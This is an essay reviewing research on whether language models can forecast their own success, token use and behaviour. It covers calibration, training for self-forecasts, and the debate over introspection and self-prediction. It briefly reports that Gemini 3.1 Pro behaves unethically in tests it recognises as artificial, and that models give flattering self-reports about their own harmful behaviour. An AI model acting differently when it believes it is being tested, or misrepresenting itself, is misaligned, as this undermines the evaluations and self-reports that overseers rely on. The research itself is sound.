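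In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to forecast their success on 1,140 short Python tasks before attempting them. Every model was overconfident, but most were better than chance at telling the tasks they would solve from those they would fail. More capable Claude models made better forecasts, but Llama and GPT models showed no such trend.

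Barkan and colleagues also tested whether the forecasts affected decisions. They offered each model nine contracts in a row, each paying $1 if the model solved a task and costing it $1 if it failed. The model could decline any contract, and it saw the results of those it accepted. They chose the tasks so that the model could solve half of them, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average, while perfect forecasts would earn 50 cents per contract offered.

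The models used their self-models to choose, since their decisions were roughly rational given their forecasts. Their overconfidence therefore led to bad choices. Some learned from failure. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half the contracts by the fifth offer, and its profits rose. GPT 4.1 hardly changed its acceptance rate and made almost no profit.

Sonnet 3.5 earned more by being cautious because it could already tell, to some extent, which tasks it could solve. That ability did not improve. Declining contracts at random would not have helped, because the average contract was worth nothing. A model that accepts half the contracts and solves 65% of those, for example, earns 0.5 × (0.65 − 0.35) = 0.15, or 15 cents per contract offered.

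Barkan and colleagues asked models for a new forecast after every tool call on 499 longer software tasks. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. Models that reasoned before answering were no better at these forecasts than models that did not.

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, ran a similar test on 100 harder tasks. A separate copy of each model made the forecasts, either from the task and the existing code or after seeing the finished attempt:

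| Model | Tasks solved | Average forecast after the attempt | Discrimination before | Discrimination after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

With 100 tasks, the differences between the last two columns could be due to chance, but seeing the attempt did not help much. In one case, a copy gave a 45% chance of success beforehand because the task required an exact setting name that it could not look up. The forecast rose to 82% after a copy saw a plausible patch, but the patch failed.

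Doubts during the work were no more informative. Claude's forecast fell from the early to the late stages in 97% of tasks, and fell slightly further on the tasks Claude went on to solve. An agent that used such doubts to decide when to give up would abandon good attempts as well as bad ones.

Telling the copies to look for bugs before forecasting reduced their overconfidence. The calibration error, which is the average gap between forecasts and success rates, fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. But GPT's forecasts fell by almost the same amount for good and bad patches, so they became no better at separating the two. A simple statistical correction of GPT's original forecasts reduced the error to 0.01. A designer who knows a model's usual success rate can therefore correct much of its overconfidence by adjusting its forecasts, but this adjustment cannot make them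 better at separating successes from failures.

### Training a model to forecast failure

Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, rewarded a small language model for accurate forecasts. At each step of a task, the model states its confidence $c$ that it will eventually succeed. When the attempt ends, the outcome $Y$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and each stated confidence earns

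$$1-(c-Y)^2$$

The best policy under this reward is to state the true probability. If that probability is 0.3, stating 0.3 earns 0.79 on average, while stating 0.9 earns 0.43.

On simulated household tasks, training cut the model's calibration error from 0.42 to below 0.12, and the model solved as many tasks as before. When an outside rule was used to select only tasks with high early confidence, the success rate was also higher with the trained model than with the untrained one. So better forecasts led to better decisions about which tasks to attempt, although the model did not make those decisions itself.

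Hathidara also found that the model could predict from its first step which tasks it would fail, but was worse at predicting which of several attempts at the same task would succeed. It had mainly learned which tasks were hard for it, rather than how to monitor its own progress.

Some of the apparent skill came from even simpler clues. In tests on recorded attempts, a predictor that used only the step number and output length discriminated better than the trained model in two of three environments. After Hathidara statistically removed these clues, the trained model still scored between 0.63 and 0.81, while the untrained model scored close to chance.

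### Forecasts of token use

An agent that weighs the benefit of further work against the resources it would use also needs to forecast those resources. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) had eight models estimate how many tokens they would use on each of 500 software tasks, which they could first inspect the code for. The highest correlation between forecast and actual use was 0.39, which accounts for about 15% of the variation. Every model tended to underestimate.

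Part of the error in forecasting token use is unavoidable because the same model can take very different routes through the same task. When a model attempted the same problem four times, its highest token count was typically about twice its lowest. *TokenCast* (2026) addresses this uncertainty by updating the forecast as the agent works and giving a range instead of a single figure.

Making the forecast also uses tokens. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 used more than twice as many tokens on the forecast as on the task, so preventing a wasted run would save fewer tokens than the forecast used. GPT-5.2's forecasts were moderately accurate and used less than 6% as many tokens as the tasks. Forecasting before every task would therefore save tokens overall if it prevented one wasted run in 16. Bai and colleagues suggest using forecasts for budget warnings but did not test whether the warnings would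 save money.

### Whether a model predicts itself better than others do

A model might forecast its own behaviour well just from knowledge of how such models usually behave. To test for self-knowledge, researchers compare its forecasts with those of another predictor that has the same information.

*Looking Inward* (2024) reports that models trained to predict their own answers did so better than other models trained on the same data. When the researchers changed a model's behaviour, its predictions changed too. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports a similar advantage for explanations. A model's explanation of its answer helped more in predicting its other answers than an explanation from a different model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger.

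One objection is that models best predict models similar to themselves, and a model is most similar to itself. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that models have an advantage in predicting themselves and attributes it to each model's access to its own learned concepts. On this view, the advantage does not show that a model observes its own processing.

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) re-examined experiments in which models had seemed to introspect. In one, a model learned from examples to predict labels that researchers had calculated from its internal activity. Singh and colleagues found that simple classifiers that saw only the input text predicted the labels as well as the model did. In another, models had to detect whether someone had altered their internal activity. Four models often reported an alteration when Singh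 and colleagues had changed only the prompt, so they may have been detecting that something was unusual without identifying the cause.

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, compared forecasts of behaviour across 12 models and nine sets of tests. One set measured how often a model gives up a correct answer when a user objects, separately for each school or university subject. The forecasts had to show where the behaviour would be more or less frequent:

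| Information given | Who forecasts what | Average correlation with behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | The model, about itself | 0.04 |
| A description of the situation | The model, about AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| The model's results in other situations | The model, about itself | 0.19 |
| The model's results in other situations | A different model, about the first | 0.28 |
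| The exact test questions | The model, about itself | 0.24 |
| The exact test questions | The model, about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| The exact test questions | Other models, about themselves | 0.35 |

More information improved predictions of a model's behaviour, but asking the model about itself did not. The average behaviour of the other models was an even better guide, with a correlation of 0.53. Blandfort and Pawar also compared each model's forecasts with every model's behaviour. The forecasts fitted the model's own behaviour only slightly better than that of other models (0.27 against 0.25). Larger models showed no clear improvement in self-knowledge.

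Asking models about themselves consistently made their answers more flattering. For harmful behaviour, they gave rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

Blandfort and Pawar also trained models on records of the models' own behaviour. This improved some forecasts but changed the behaviour, so a trained model partly described how it had behaved before training. AIQI's predictors face the same difficulty in theory.

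These results need not contradict *Looking Inward*, which tested how well models predict their own answers to single prompts. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a model computes something about its answer whenever it processes a prompt, so training can teach it to report this. However, the model's rate of giving in across hundreds of conversations does not appear in any single computation. An overview, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), calls the evidence for privileged access mixed.

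*The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025) shows how poorly models can predict even their own single answers. The researchers asked each model to write a question it would probably get wrong and supply the correct answer. Nearly all the models wrote factual questions they could clearly answer. None objected that a model able to supply the answer should also be able to answer the question.

### The hypothesis that language models are self-predictors

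A 2026 hypothesis gives self-prediction a much larger role. It holds that a language model acts by predicting what will happen, including its own behaviour, and that its output then helps make the prediction true. On this view, an action is anything that becomes more likely because the system predicts it. If a solar controller turns its panel east whenever it predicts that the panel will turn east, then turning the panel is an action, but the sunrise is not, because predicting it does not make it more likely. Unlike Self-AIXI, such a system needs no separate measure of value to choose its actions.

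For single words, the hypothesis is almost true by definition. A model that gives a word a probability of 0.7 will produce it 70% of the time if the program running it samples directly from the model's probabilities. The stronger claim is that models also predict themselves over long stretches of behaviour and act accordingly.

Supporters point to Gemini 3.1 Pro, which sometimes behaves unethically in tests it has recognised as artificial. It does so more readily when it takes the test for a puzzle or simulation than when it suspects a trap. A system that continues the story it thinks it is in could behave this way, but so could a system with fixed preferences that tries to do what the tester wants, or that sees no harm in misbehaving where nothing is real.

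Measurements of long-range self-prediction count against the stronger claim. A system that acted on accurate predictions of itself should forecast its own behaviour better than it forecasts other models' behaviour, and Blandfort and Pawar found almost no such advantage. This evidence would be weaker if the predictions guiding a model's behaviour differed from those it states when asked. But the two are at least sometimes connected, since Barkan and colleagues found that stated forecasts predicted which contracts the models accepted.

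A better test would change only a model's predictions about itself and check whether its behaviour changes to match. Blandfort and Pawar's training changed both the predictions and the behaviour, as expected if self-predictions influence behaviour. But training on records of behaviour can also change that behaviour directly, and their experiment does not separate this direct effect from any effect of the predictions.
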